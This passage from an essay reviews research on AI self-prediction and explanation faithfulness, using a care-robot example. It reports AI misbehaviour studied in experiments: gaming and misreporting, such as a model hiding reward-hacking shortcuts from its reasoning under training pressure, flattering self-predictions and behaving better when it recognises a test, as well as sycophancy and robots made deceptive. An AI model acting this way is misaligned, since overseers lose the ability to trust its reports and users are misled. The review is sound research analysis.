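Some remaining disagreement is about what to call a successful self-prediction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. He calls this ability self-modelling or self-simulation, and reserves "introspection" for reports about a model's present internal state. To test for introspection, he inserted the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capitals, into a model's network and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

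In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) say that to introspect, a model must have privileged access and must also represent its own states as states of itself. They compare the second condition to a program being able to look up descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. They say self-simulation meets only the first condition. A model could get from "Mount" to "Fuji" to its second letter, "u", without representing the fact that it was thinking of Fuji.

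Singh and colleagues also doubt that Lindsey's method detects introspection. When they pushed four open models towards a concept using only the prompt, the models often reported an injection that hadn't happened. The models may therefore have noticed that something was unusual without knowing what. The team had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested.

Winfield's robots don't monitor their own states either, and wouldn't need to in order to answer a what-if question. But a language model that only simulates itself can say that it would phone the user's daughter without any special insight into why it would do so.

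### Asking a fresh copy

To predict what it would do in a described situation, a language model can try to simulate itself internally, or it can send the description to a fresh copy of itself and read the reply. Christian and Mazor (2026) compared the two approaches in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*.

The researchers wanted models to say what they would decide if they didn't know a person's race or gender. They took 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, in which "yes" was always good for the person concerned. They wrote a version of each for every combination of two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote 65 versions that mentioned neither race nor gender. A model's answer to one of these is its blinded answer, the decision it actually makes without that information.

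The models were GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate a score called a logit. Christian and Mazor subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes":

response = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(P(yes) ÷ P(no))

A response of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a positive response means "yes" is more likely. If a model's blind response is 0, an error of 1.34 logits towards "yes" raises the probability of that answer from 50% to 79%, and an error of 5.46 logits raises it to 99.6%.

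The table shows how far the models' answers were, on average, from their blinded answers:

| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what it would decide if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a version without them, after seeing the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

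The models came closest when they weren't asked to imagine anything, and did worst when asked to predict their blinded decision. The instructions somewhat reduced the differences between groups but also shifted the answers overall. Qwen, for instance, became much more likely to say "yes" when it answered as if it didn't know. It may have been acting out its idea of a fair-minded decision-maker, though the experiment can't show this.

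In one case, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men for a scholarship, but when it had to answer as if it didn't know the applicants' gender, it overcorrected and favoured women more strongly than it had favoured men.

Errors in logits can look more serious than they are. If a response falls from 10 to 5 logits, the probability of "yes" drops only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The average errors therefore don't show how often a model would have reached a different decision.

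The last row of the table shows that removing the information from the text isn't enough if the original is still in the conversation. The researchers supplied a clean version of the scenario as though the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that version. This removed any detectable preference for a race or gender, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than those the model gave with no instruction.

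Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy and returns its reply. The models decided for themselves whether to use it:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B used the tool | GPT-4.1 used the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% |
| Don't discriminate | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 30% | 24% |
| Say what you would decide if you didn't know | 8% | 35% |

So even when the question practically described the tool, GPT-4.1 guessed about two-thirds of the time and Qwen more than nine times in ten.

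The models also made mistakes when they wrote prompts for their copies. Under the two instructions that led models to call copies often, GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left in a "he" or "she" in 33% of calls when it had to ignore race and gender, and in 18% when it had to answer as if it didn't know them. Qwen left in a pronoun in 78% and 65% of calls. It also stated the gender outright in 16% and 10%, and the race in 8% and 7%. Sometimes a model sent the description without the question, even though the copy couldn't read the rest of the conversation.

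To find out whether the models would accept a copy's decision, the researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves. They showed each model a "yes" from its copy and, separately, a "no", then weighted the results by how likely the copy was to give each reply:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after a yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after a no)

Suppose a copy of the model says "yes" 70% of the time, and the model follows a "yes" in 95% of cases and overrides a "no" in 10%. The model then says "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, almost the same as the copy's 0.7.

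Both models overwhelmingly accepted the copy's decision. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant preference for any group remained. Christian and Mazor don't say how often the models overrode the copy in these decisions. The copies received correct prompts, so the result shows how the models use a good simulation. The models' own faulty prompts would presumably have led to worse answers.

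The researchers give override rates for a second experiment, in which models took sides in 60 disputes, for example between roommates over the washing-up. The models read both accounts, and the prompt said which was the user's. Swapping the user's side moved their support by 16.10 logits for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be biased in the user's favour, it leaned against the user by 5.94 logits.

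A blinded copy of each model saw the same accounts labelled with random letters. GPT-4.1 overrode its copy in 21% of cases overall, 17% when the copy favoured the user and 24% when it didn't. Qwen's corresponding rates were 6% and 11%, but its overall rate was 15%, higher than both, so these figures can't all come from the same calculation.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they took the user's side after seeing an unbiased answer. The evidence for favouritism is that the models overrode copies that disagreed with the user more often than copies that agreed, by five to seven percentage points. Since they sometimes overrode copies that agreed, they must also have had other reasons or been inconsistent. Still, a developer can read the prompt to the copy and its reply, and so see when a model has rejected its own blinded judgement,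 whereas a simulation inside the network leaves no such record.

In the disputes, the models used the tool poorly when they could choose whether to call it. Qwen almost never called it. GPT-4.1 called it 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the instruction, but often gave the copy too little information. As with "if I fell down", the hard part is turning the question into a complete situation. A care robot that asked its copy "What would you do if the user fell?" would get another guess. Instead, it would have to give the copy the sensor readings it would receive after a fall and leave out the conversation about falling.

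### Why the right answer is a distribution

Even with a perfect prompt, a single reply from a copy of the model can mislead. A language model usually picks its next word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. A complete prediction must give each likely action and its probability.

Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked to name an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If asked what that second letter would be, a model that knows itself well should say "a" and "e" in the same proportions.

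They tested this by sampling 20 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. On a task with animals, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training one model to predict the other only cut the error to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so the models must have got the other probabilities from somewhere else. This is some of the best evidence for self-simulation, although Llama improved less on other properties.

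Randomness matters more when an agent takes many actions. If it takes its most likely action 90% of the time at every step, it follows the most likely path in only about 12% of 20-step runs (0.9^20). If it narrates that path as what it "would do", the narration doesn't match the other 88%. Some of those runs may differ only in trivial ways, such as the wording of a question, but in others a care robot might never phone for help.

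Running the copy repeatedly gives an estimate of how likely each action is. With 20 runs, an action that really occurs 70% of the time will typically show up in 60% to 80% of them. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 responses per prompt when testing their models and 10 when training them. Simulating a robot crossing a flat 30 times would take much more computation than generating 30 replies to a written prompt.

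Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, doesn't always remove the variation. When Christian and Mazor did this with GPT-4.1, its probabilities still varied substantially between identical calls because of how the provider spreads the work over many computers, so they averaged 50 calls. A prediction made at zero temperature would also describe the wrong agent if the real one ran at a higher temperature.

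### What agents say and what they do

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made a larger comparison of stated and actual behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones, running the leading models both with and without written reasoning. The nine sets of tests covered things like giving in to pressure, lying, cheating on tasks and breaking a company's rules while using tools.

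Each test measures how often a model does something in a range of situations. For example, one test measures how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The researchers asked the models to predict these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 means they are no help.

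The right-hand column of the table is for a set of tests that offer an agent the chance to do serious harm, such as blackmailing someone:

| Basis of the prediction | All nine sets | Serious harm by agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| The model's answer after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| The same, but about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.27 |
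| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| The model's behaviour in similar, made-up scenarios | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.30 |

The models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Their answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). They seem to have inferred their answers from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The three leading models had a somewhat better general idea but no detectable advantage in predicting themselves.

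Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. Working from a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it did.

Running the model in made-up scenarios is the closest of these methods to self-simulation. It worked best for serious harm by agents but poorly overall, and basing the scenarios on the real test questions didn't help. A real run is evidence about a different situation only if both share whatever drives the behaviour, which is hard to identify in advance.

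These results look much worse than Binder and colleagues', but the questions were different. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network can work out one short answer in a single pass, but not how often it does something across many situations. The model would have to retrieve that rate from memory, and ordinary training does little to make it store such rates.

Fine-tuning four models on single prompts improved their predictions about single prompts, and fine-tuning on rates improved their predictions of rates, but neither kind of training improved the other kind of prediction. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. An e-puck robot that used a better model of itself to choose its actions would have the same problem.

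A question about one particular fall involves a long series of actions, though not a rate across many situations. In the tests with long interactions, the models saw only the opening situation, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that the models may have predicted poorly partly because the rest was hard to foresee.

Many agents also reason in writing before each action, and a quick prediction skips that reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 moves. For 1,276 of those moves, they interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction.

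In the first tenth of its reasoning, the model assigned a probability of 0.35 to the move it eventually made, not much better than the 0.25 expected from choosing randomly among four directions. By the last quarter, the probability was 0.92. The model's preferred direction changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through. An agent that answers a what-if question immediately may therefore be reporting a preference that it would abandon after some thought, so a faithful simulation has to include the reasoning.

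A model can also fail to act on what it knows. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though it correctly answered, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. If asked beforehand whether it would walk into a wall, it would probably have said no. Three hand-picked examples can't show how common this is.

### When the agent recognises a test

All these comparisons rely on the agent behaving in a test as it does elsewhere. If the agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual, a flattering self-prediction may look accurate.

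Suppose an agent misuses a tool in 20% of real cases and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2% of tests it recognises. If it recognises three-quarters of the tests, the measured rate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%. If the agent predicted 5%, it would seem to know itself well, even though it would misuse the tool four times as often in real use. A correct prediction of 20% would seem exaggerated.

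Blandfort and Pawar say their method can't detect whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Several of the leading models showed almost no variation in the tests of agents, often because they hardly ever misbehaved. These models may be safe, or they may have noticed the test. Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't would help only partly, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues cite this as a case where no clean experiment can establish what caused the behaviour. Researchers can remove obvious clues, such as implausible names or a temptation that comes too conveniently, and see whether the behaviour changes, but if it doesn't, they may have missed a clue.

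A copy that answers what-if questions can have the same problem. If its prompt says that a fall is imaginary, it may give the answer people seem to want. Christian and Mazor's blinded copies received an ordinary request for a decision, with no hint that another copy would use the answer. A care robot's copy should likewise receive the simulated fall in the same form as a real one, with the same kind of sensor readings and the same tools. The copy's phone tool would have to look real but not place a call.

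## When is the narrative faithful to the agent?

A robot's statement that "I'd phone your daughter because I'd be worried about you" is easy to believe, whatever the robot would really do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. In their example, a judge consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the program's explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasoning that the program never used.

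Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinions of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the system and wouldn't need the explanation. By this standard, the satisfaction ratings that Krarup's volunteers gave to explanations of a warehouse plan are evidence only of plausibility.

They also warn against trusting a method because its design seems to guarantee faithfulness. Simulation is attractive because the same code responds to the real fall and the simulated one, but somebody still has to test whether the simulated robot does what the real one does. Every explanation simplifies, so there will always be cases where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would therefore rather know how faithful a method is for a particular system or kind of situation than get a simple yes or no. A robot's answers might be reliable for falls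 in the living room and poor for falls on the stairs.

### Four links in the chain

A simulated answer about a fall depends on four links. Each has its own test, and the rates here are invented:

| What has to be right | Rate | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understands the described situation | 0.95 | Show the questioner the starting state it sets up |
| The simulated world behaves like the real one | 0.90 | Replay the real robot's recorded movements in the simulator and compare the results |
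| The simulated self decides like the real one | 0.90 | Give both the same recorded sensor readings and compare their choices |
| The words match the trace | 0.95 | Look for each claim in the trace |

If the errors are independent, all four links hold in about 73% of the robot's answers (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73). The other 27% contain at least one error, even though no single link fails more than 10% of the time.

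The errors probably aren't independent. An odd question, such as one about falling off a ladder in the garden, is likely to cause errors at several points at once. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, 90% of the answers would be error-free, compared with 70% if they never overlapped. Overlap raises the share of error-free answers, but it concentrates the errors in unusual situations, which are the ones people most need to ask about.

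The answer can be right even when the simulation contains an error. If the user means the bedroom and the robot simulates the living room, it may still correctly say that it would phone her daughter. Errors in the robot's model of itself are more serious for faithfulness, because the narrative then describes a different robot.

Separate tests show where improvement would help most. A perfect simulated world would raise the 0.73 to 0.81, while perfect narration would raise it only to 0.77. The manufacturer should also stage some falls with an actor and compare the robot's answers with what it then does, since errors can combine in ways the separate tests miss.

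If a language model answers straight away, instead of consulting a fresh copy of itself as in Christian and Mazor's experiment, testers have none of these links to check.

### A forecast is not yet a reason

A narrative can correctly predict what an agent will do without explaining why. A neighbour who has watched the robot for a year could tell its user "It'll phone your daughter" without knowing the reason. If the robot simulates itself and produces the same sentence, the user learns no more than the neighbour could have told her, though she may want to know why the robot would make the call.

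The usual reply is that a simulator can run the fall again with one thing changed. Suppose the user falls in the living room in the afternoon and says nothing. The robot simulates this fall and then three variations:

| Change | What the simulated robot does |
|---|---|
| None | Phones her daughter after 21 seconds |
| She says she is fine | Doesn't phone |
| It is the middle of the night | Phones her daughter after 21 seconds |
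| She falls in the bedroom | Phones her daughter after 26 seconds |

In these runs, whether the robot phones depends on her silence and not on the time of day, and the room affects only how soon it phones. The robot now has grounds for saying "I'd phone because you hadn't answered."

Changing one thing at a time can still miss a cause. Suppose the robot phones if she doesn't answer or if it can't reach her, and she is lying silent behind a shut door. If the robot simulates the same fall with the door open, it still phones. If it simulates the fall with the door shut but has her answer, it still phones. Neither fact seems to matter, although together they are the whole reason for the call. The robot would have to change both at once to find that out.

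Causes can also combine so that each is necessary. Karvonen and colleagues examined this in the language model that misdescribed a computer function because its inputs were named "max" and "min". The model described the function correctly about 13% of the time with both names in place. Replacing only "max" raised this to 83%, and replacing only "min" raised it to 93%, so an explanation based on only one of the names would have been incomplete.

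Even a complete set of runs shows only how the agent's actions depend on its situation. Suppose two robots both phone after ten seconds of silence. One follows a rule that says to do so. The other keeps estimating how likely it is that the user is unconscious, and its estimate crosses the threshold for phoning after ten seconds. Both robots could produce the same results in all four runs in the table. Jacovi and Goldberg note that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These robots would be a counterexample if they behaved alike in every situation. If they don't, they will differ in a fall that nobody has simulated. For example, if the user groans, the first robot may count the groan as an answer, while the second may take it as a bad sign.

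How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. She can find out from the runs whether shouting "I'm fine" would prevent the call, but an engineer who wants to know how the robot will treat a groan has to examine the controller. That is easy when the controller consists of written rules and very hard when it is a neural network.

### Reasons composed after the act

An agent can also give reasons without simulating anything. Ehsan and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to explain its moves in a video game in human-sounding language, using explanations that people had given while playing. These explanations are post-hoc rationales because they describe what a person might have been thinking, and the process that generates them doesn't need access to what caused the agent's move.

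Jacovi and Goldberg use programs trained on people's explanations as their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness. Such a program learns which reasons people give, and nothing in its training rewards it for finding the agent's own reasons. Its explanations can still be right, and they can be tested. If the program explains a move to the left as avoiding a truck, somebody can remove the truck and see whether the agent still moves left. The same test applies to a simulator's explanation, but the simulator produces the evidence as part of finding the answer.

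### Does written reasoning show what drives an answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning can still be unfaithful, even though it seems more trustworthy than a rationale written afterwards, because a model can favor a particular answer from the start and interpret the evidence to suit it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) drew attention to this problem in models that write out their reasoning.

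Researchers measure faithfulness by planting a cue in a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and running the model with and without it. If the cue changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the cue. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) found cues that changed 35% of the open model gpt-oss-120b's answers to a set of exam questions. On a set of logic questions, a second model that read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected only 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer.

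Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and neither did a larger model. Qwen3-235B's reasoning was no more revealing than that of Qwen3-4B, which is about a sixtieth of its size. Hase and Potts tested open models from 2025, so these figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

Planted cues are artificial, but Karvonen and colleagues found similar cases in prompts from real conversations. One user asked for a short story about two shows from a list of fourteen. The model, Qwen3-8B, chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

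A model's reasoning can also leave out the cause of its response altogether. Another user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". In 29 of 30 responses, the model made Wilson a seeker of peace, as he was in reality. In 27 of the 30, it planned the story's events in detail in its reasoning without mentioning how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced his name with an invented one, the model made the character a seeker of peace only 3 times.

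Suppose a language model controls the care robot and reasons in writing before it acts. In a simulated fall, it might write, "She hasn't answered, so I should phone her daughter." If the narrator gives that sentence as the robot's reason, it may be repeating a rationale that didn't cause the decision. The stated reason has better support if the robot doesn't phone the daughter in a second simulation where the user answers.

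### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a model's behaviour, so they can't check an explanation against them. Instead, they can give the explanation to an observer and measure how well the observer predicts what the model does in related situations. They call this measure counterfactual simulatability.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins can swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the same model to answer that starfish can swim. If it answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about dolphins was correct.

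They score an explanation in two ways. Precision is the share of the reader's expectations that the model fulfils. Generality is the variety of situations in which the explanation gives the reader something to expect:

generality = 1 − average similarity between those situations

An explanation that applies only to an almost identical question can be precise but isn't much use.

The researchers had people check the explanations of GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, for two tasks:

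| Task | When the model wrote its explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | Before its answer | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Summarising news | After its answer | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Giving medical advice | Before its answer | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Giving medical advice | After its answer | 0.26 | 0.59 |

The model's answers to similar patients contained only about half of the medical advice that its explanations led readers to expect. This figure is rough because the program that split the explanations into separate points was correct only 57% of the time for medical advice. In both tasks, explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written after it.

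A knowledgeable observer can predict well without any explanation, so researchers using this measure have to compare the observer's predictions with and without one. As with the repeated runs of the fall, researchers cannot infer anything about the computation inside the model from a good score.

### Explaining behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to apply this measure to behaviour that nobody had planted. It works in four steps:

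1. It runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. A separate judge rates how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

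In one investigation, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the agent changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

The researchers found many of the explanations compelling, but they based their tests on the measured effects of the edits rather than treating the explanations as the truth. An observer reads the original conversation and a claim that an edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. False claims aren't easy to spot, because the agent had thought each one promising enough to test.

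The researchers then asked whether tools that read a network's internal activity would help the observer. The observer was Claude Opus 4.8, and the claims were about Gemma-3-27B. The scores give the chance that the observer rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| What the observer could consult | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 |
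| Also a model that answers questions about the network's activity | 0.810 |
| Also a model that describes the activity in words | 0.808 |
| Also a tool that splits the activity into labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and two made another observer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticeably worse at predicting. The tools often detected both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but almost never the connection between them. The tool that describes activity in words explicitly stated the right kind of causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims.

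Sometimes looking inside the network led the observer to a plausible but wrong explanation. A user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc". The tool's descriptions of Gemma's internals mentioned examples of famous streamers, so the observer concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for its fame. In fact, Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, as the observer had judged before it saw the descriptions.

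Looking inside networks could still be useful despite these results. The researchers let the tools read the network's activity but not change it, because an observer who can intervene is close to running the experiment. They also studied behaviour that edits to a prompt could explain, and tools for reading a network may be more useful where no such experiment exists. But for a care robot controlled by a neural network, rerunning the fall with one thing changed is currently a better source of reasons than a description of the network's activity.

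### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training material. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked if an edit would change its behaviour, and another to write a full explanation. They then tested both on stories from people who wanted to know if they had behaved badly. Each user had added an opinion, and the model had agreed with it. The table shows how often the model said the opinion had influenced its verdict:

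| What the model learned to do | When the opinion mattered | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of an edit | 82% | 9% |
| Write a full explanation | 84% | 82% |

The model that wrote explanations had learned to cite the user's opinion as the cause almost regardless of whether it mattered. Judged only on the cases where the opinion did matter, its explanations would have seemed very honest. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, did better after the same training, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it mattered and 31% of those where it didn't.

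On behaviour from real conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. Strong observers already predicted well from the conversation, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse. The researchers caution that a substantially correct explanation may not settle the particular claim an observer has to judge.

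Hase and Potts trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts the answer to the version without the cue.
3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. If not, the first model rewrites it to say openly that the cue influenced the answer, with up to ten attempts.
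4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

The researchers needed a score that a model couldn't raise by blaming the cue every time. They used

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A model that always attributed its answers to the cue would be right about every answer the cue influenced and wrong about all the others, so it would score √(1 × 0) = 0.

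For gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions. On the logic questions, the simulator went from detecting 12% of influenced answers to detecting 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asking for faithful reasoning was much less effective. Even when Hase and Potts described the test in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored about 25 points lower than it did after training.

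In one example, a woman told the model that she had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving and that she didn't think it was a big deal. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave reasons that didn't mention her opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally say so, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still agreed with her, and the training had rewarded it for admitting an influence, not for resisting it.

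The simulator's accuracy improved much less, by about 2 points, for more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different mineral. On two of the four sets of questions, predictions made from the answers alone improved as well, so even this gain came from the model becoming more consistent rather than from its reasoning becoming more informative.

Cues *against* an answer were another weak point. Training raised Qwen3-235B's score from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The researchers also found no transfer between cues and general changes, so they had to train for each separately. A robot trained to explain how it responds to falls might therefore get no better at explaining how it responds to a fire.

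### When training puts pressure on the narrative

A developer who sees a model reason about cheating may want to penalize that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts that score well without properly doing the task also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts at the start and 36.4% by the end. If the 26% increase reflects the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number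 left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the training process could no longer access the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

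The pressure can also be indirect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers penalised models for drifting too far from the way they wrote before training. The models learned to cheat on their tasks, but their reasoning described how to solve the tasks properly. Presumably cheating earned the reward, and honest-sounding reasoning kept the penalty low.

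A care robot's manufacturer could create the same problem by training the narrator on users' ratings. If the robot said "I'd stay in the kitchen until you called me", users would rate the answer badly. The narrator would learn to say something more reassuring, but the robot would still stay in the kitchen. Hase and Potts's training also shapes what a model writes, but it rewards the reasoning only when predictions based on it are right. A manufacturer could similarly score each narrative by how well it matches what the robot does in a staged fall.

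### Narrating a run the agent does not intend

An agent that can simulate itself can also simulate behaviour it doesn't intend and present it as a forecast. The runs that a consequence engine rejects would still make coherent stories. Suppose the robot would stay on its charger after someone falls, but it narrates a run in which it comes to help. Its words would match a trace exactly, so a program that compares the two would find no error. To catch this, the program also has to confirm that the robot's normal controller chose the actions in the trace.

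Winfield reports that he and a colleague found it "surprisingly easy" to turn their ethical robot into a deceptive one, which behaved competitively or aggressively towards the robot standing in for a person. He also describes an experiment by Gray and Breazeal in which a robot simulated its possible actions and how a person would interpret them, then chose actions that misled the person about what it was doing. A robot could choose its answers in the same way, by predicting which one would leave the user calmest.

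Such a robot might mislead her only because its designers gave it the goal of keeping her calm. A tester could catch this by running the same fall on a separate copy of the controller and comparing the result with the robot's answer, as long as the copy doesn't share the goal of reassuring whoever asks.

### When the answer changes the agent

An honest forecast can become true or false because someone hears it. Limpijankit and colleagues tested their method by letting GPT-4 Turbo see its original explanation while it answered the related questions. Precision rose to 1.00 because the model now followed the explanation.

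The same could happen with a care robot that runs on a language model. If it remembers having said "I'd phone your daughter", it may phone her for that reason, even if it would otherwise have called an ambulance. A copy that hasn't seen the conversation would then predict the wrong action. The simulation therefore has to include the robot's memory of its answer, although the copy may then just repeat that answer.

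A designer could use this by treating the answer as a promise. The robot would store what it said and act accordingly unless there was a good reason not to. That would make its answers more dependable, but keeping a promise is not evidence that the robot described its controller correctly when it answered.

Training an agent to explain itself can also change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this in one version of Qwen3-8B by penalising changes to its ordinary replies, and its behaviour stayed almost the same. The penalty did not make the model's predictions about itself more accurate, but they were still about the model that people would be using.

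The user may also change her behaviour after hearing the answer. Suppose the robot says, "I'd phone your daughter", and she doesn't want to worry her daughter. She decides that if she ever falls, she will call out "I'm fine" even if she is hurt. The forecast is now wrong, because the robot won't phone. "I'd phone your daughter if you didn't answer" would still be true, but it would also tell her how to stop the robot from getting help when she needs it.

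## Do these explanations help people predict the agent?

Winfield hoped that a care robot's answers would help its user build a better model of it. The obvious test is to let her question the robot, then describe a fall she hasn't asked about and ask her what the robot would do. Her trust in the robot, her satisfaction with its answers and her feeling that she understands it are separate from her ability to predict it. Trusting the robot to help will leave her worse off if it stays on its charger when she falls.

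Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the full procedure helps people predict a robot. In that procedure, the robot interprets a person's question, sets up its internal model, runs it and narrates the result. According to Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind*, Winfield next planned an experiment in which the listener was another robot. A language model judged AXIS's explanations of driving, and Wallbridge and Zhang had not yet tested their replays on people. Researchers have tested parts of the procedure with human participants, but mostly with agents in simple computer games.

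### The nearest experiment

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. When a user asks why an agent went down around a wall instead of up, the program simulates the path the agent would take and the path it would take if made to go up first. It compares the two using "influence predictors", extra networks trained alongside the agent to estimate how strongly each source of reward or danger affects each place. It then describes the difference in words, for example by saying that going up would mean passing the stairs and that "going down feels safer".

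In the experiment, 81 people watched an agent head for a green square on a grid with coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. They had to predict whether it would go up or down. The researchers made sure that everyone's first prediction was wrong by deciding which shape was dangerous only after the participant had chosen. Participants then saw the right answer, with or without an explanation, and made predictions for two more episodes:

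| What participants saw besides the right answer | Participants | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 55% |
| A map of the values the agent had learned | 19 | 63% |
| The average value of each path | 21 | 67% |
| The difference between the paths in words | 21 | 86% |

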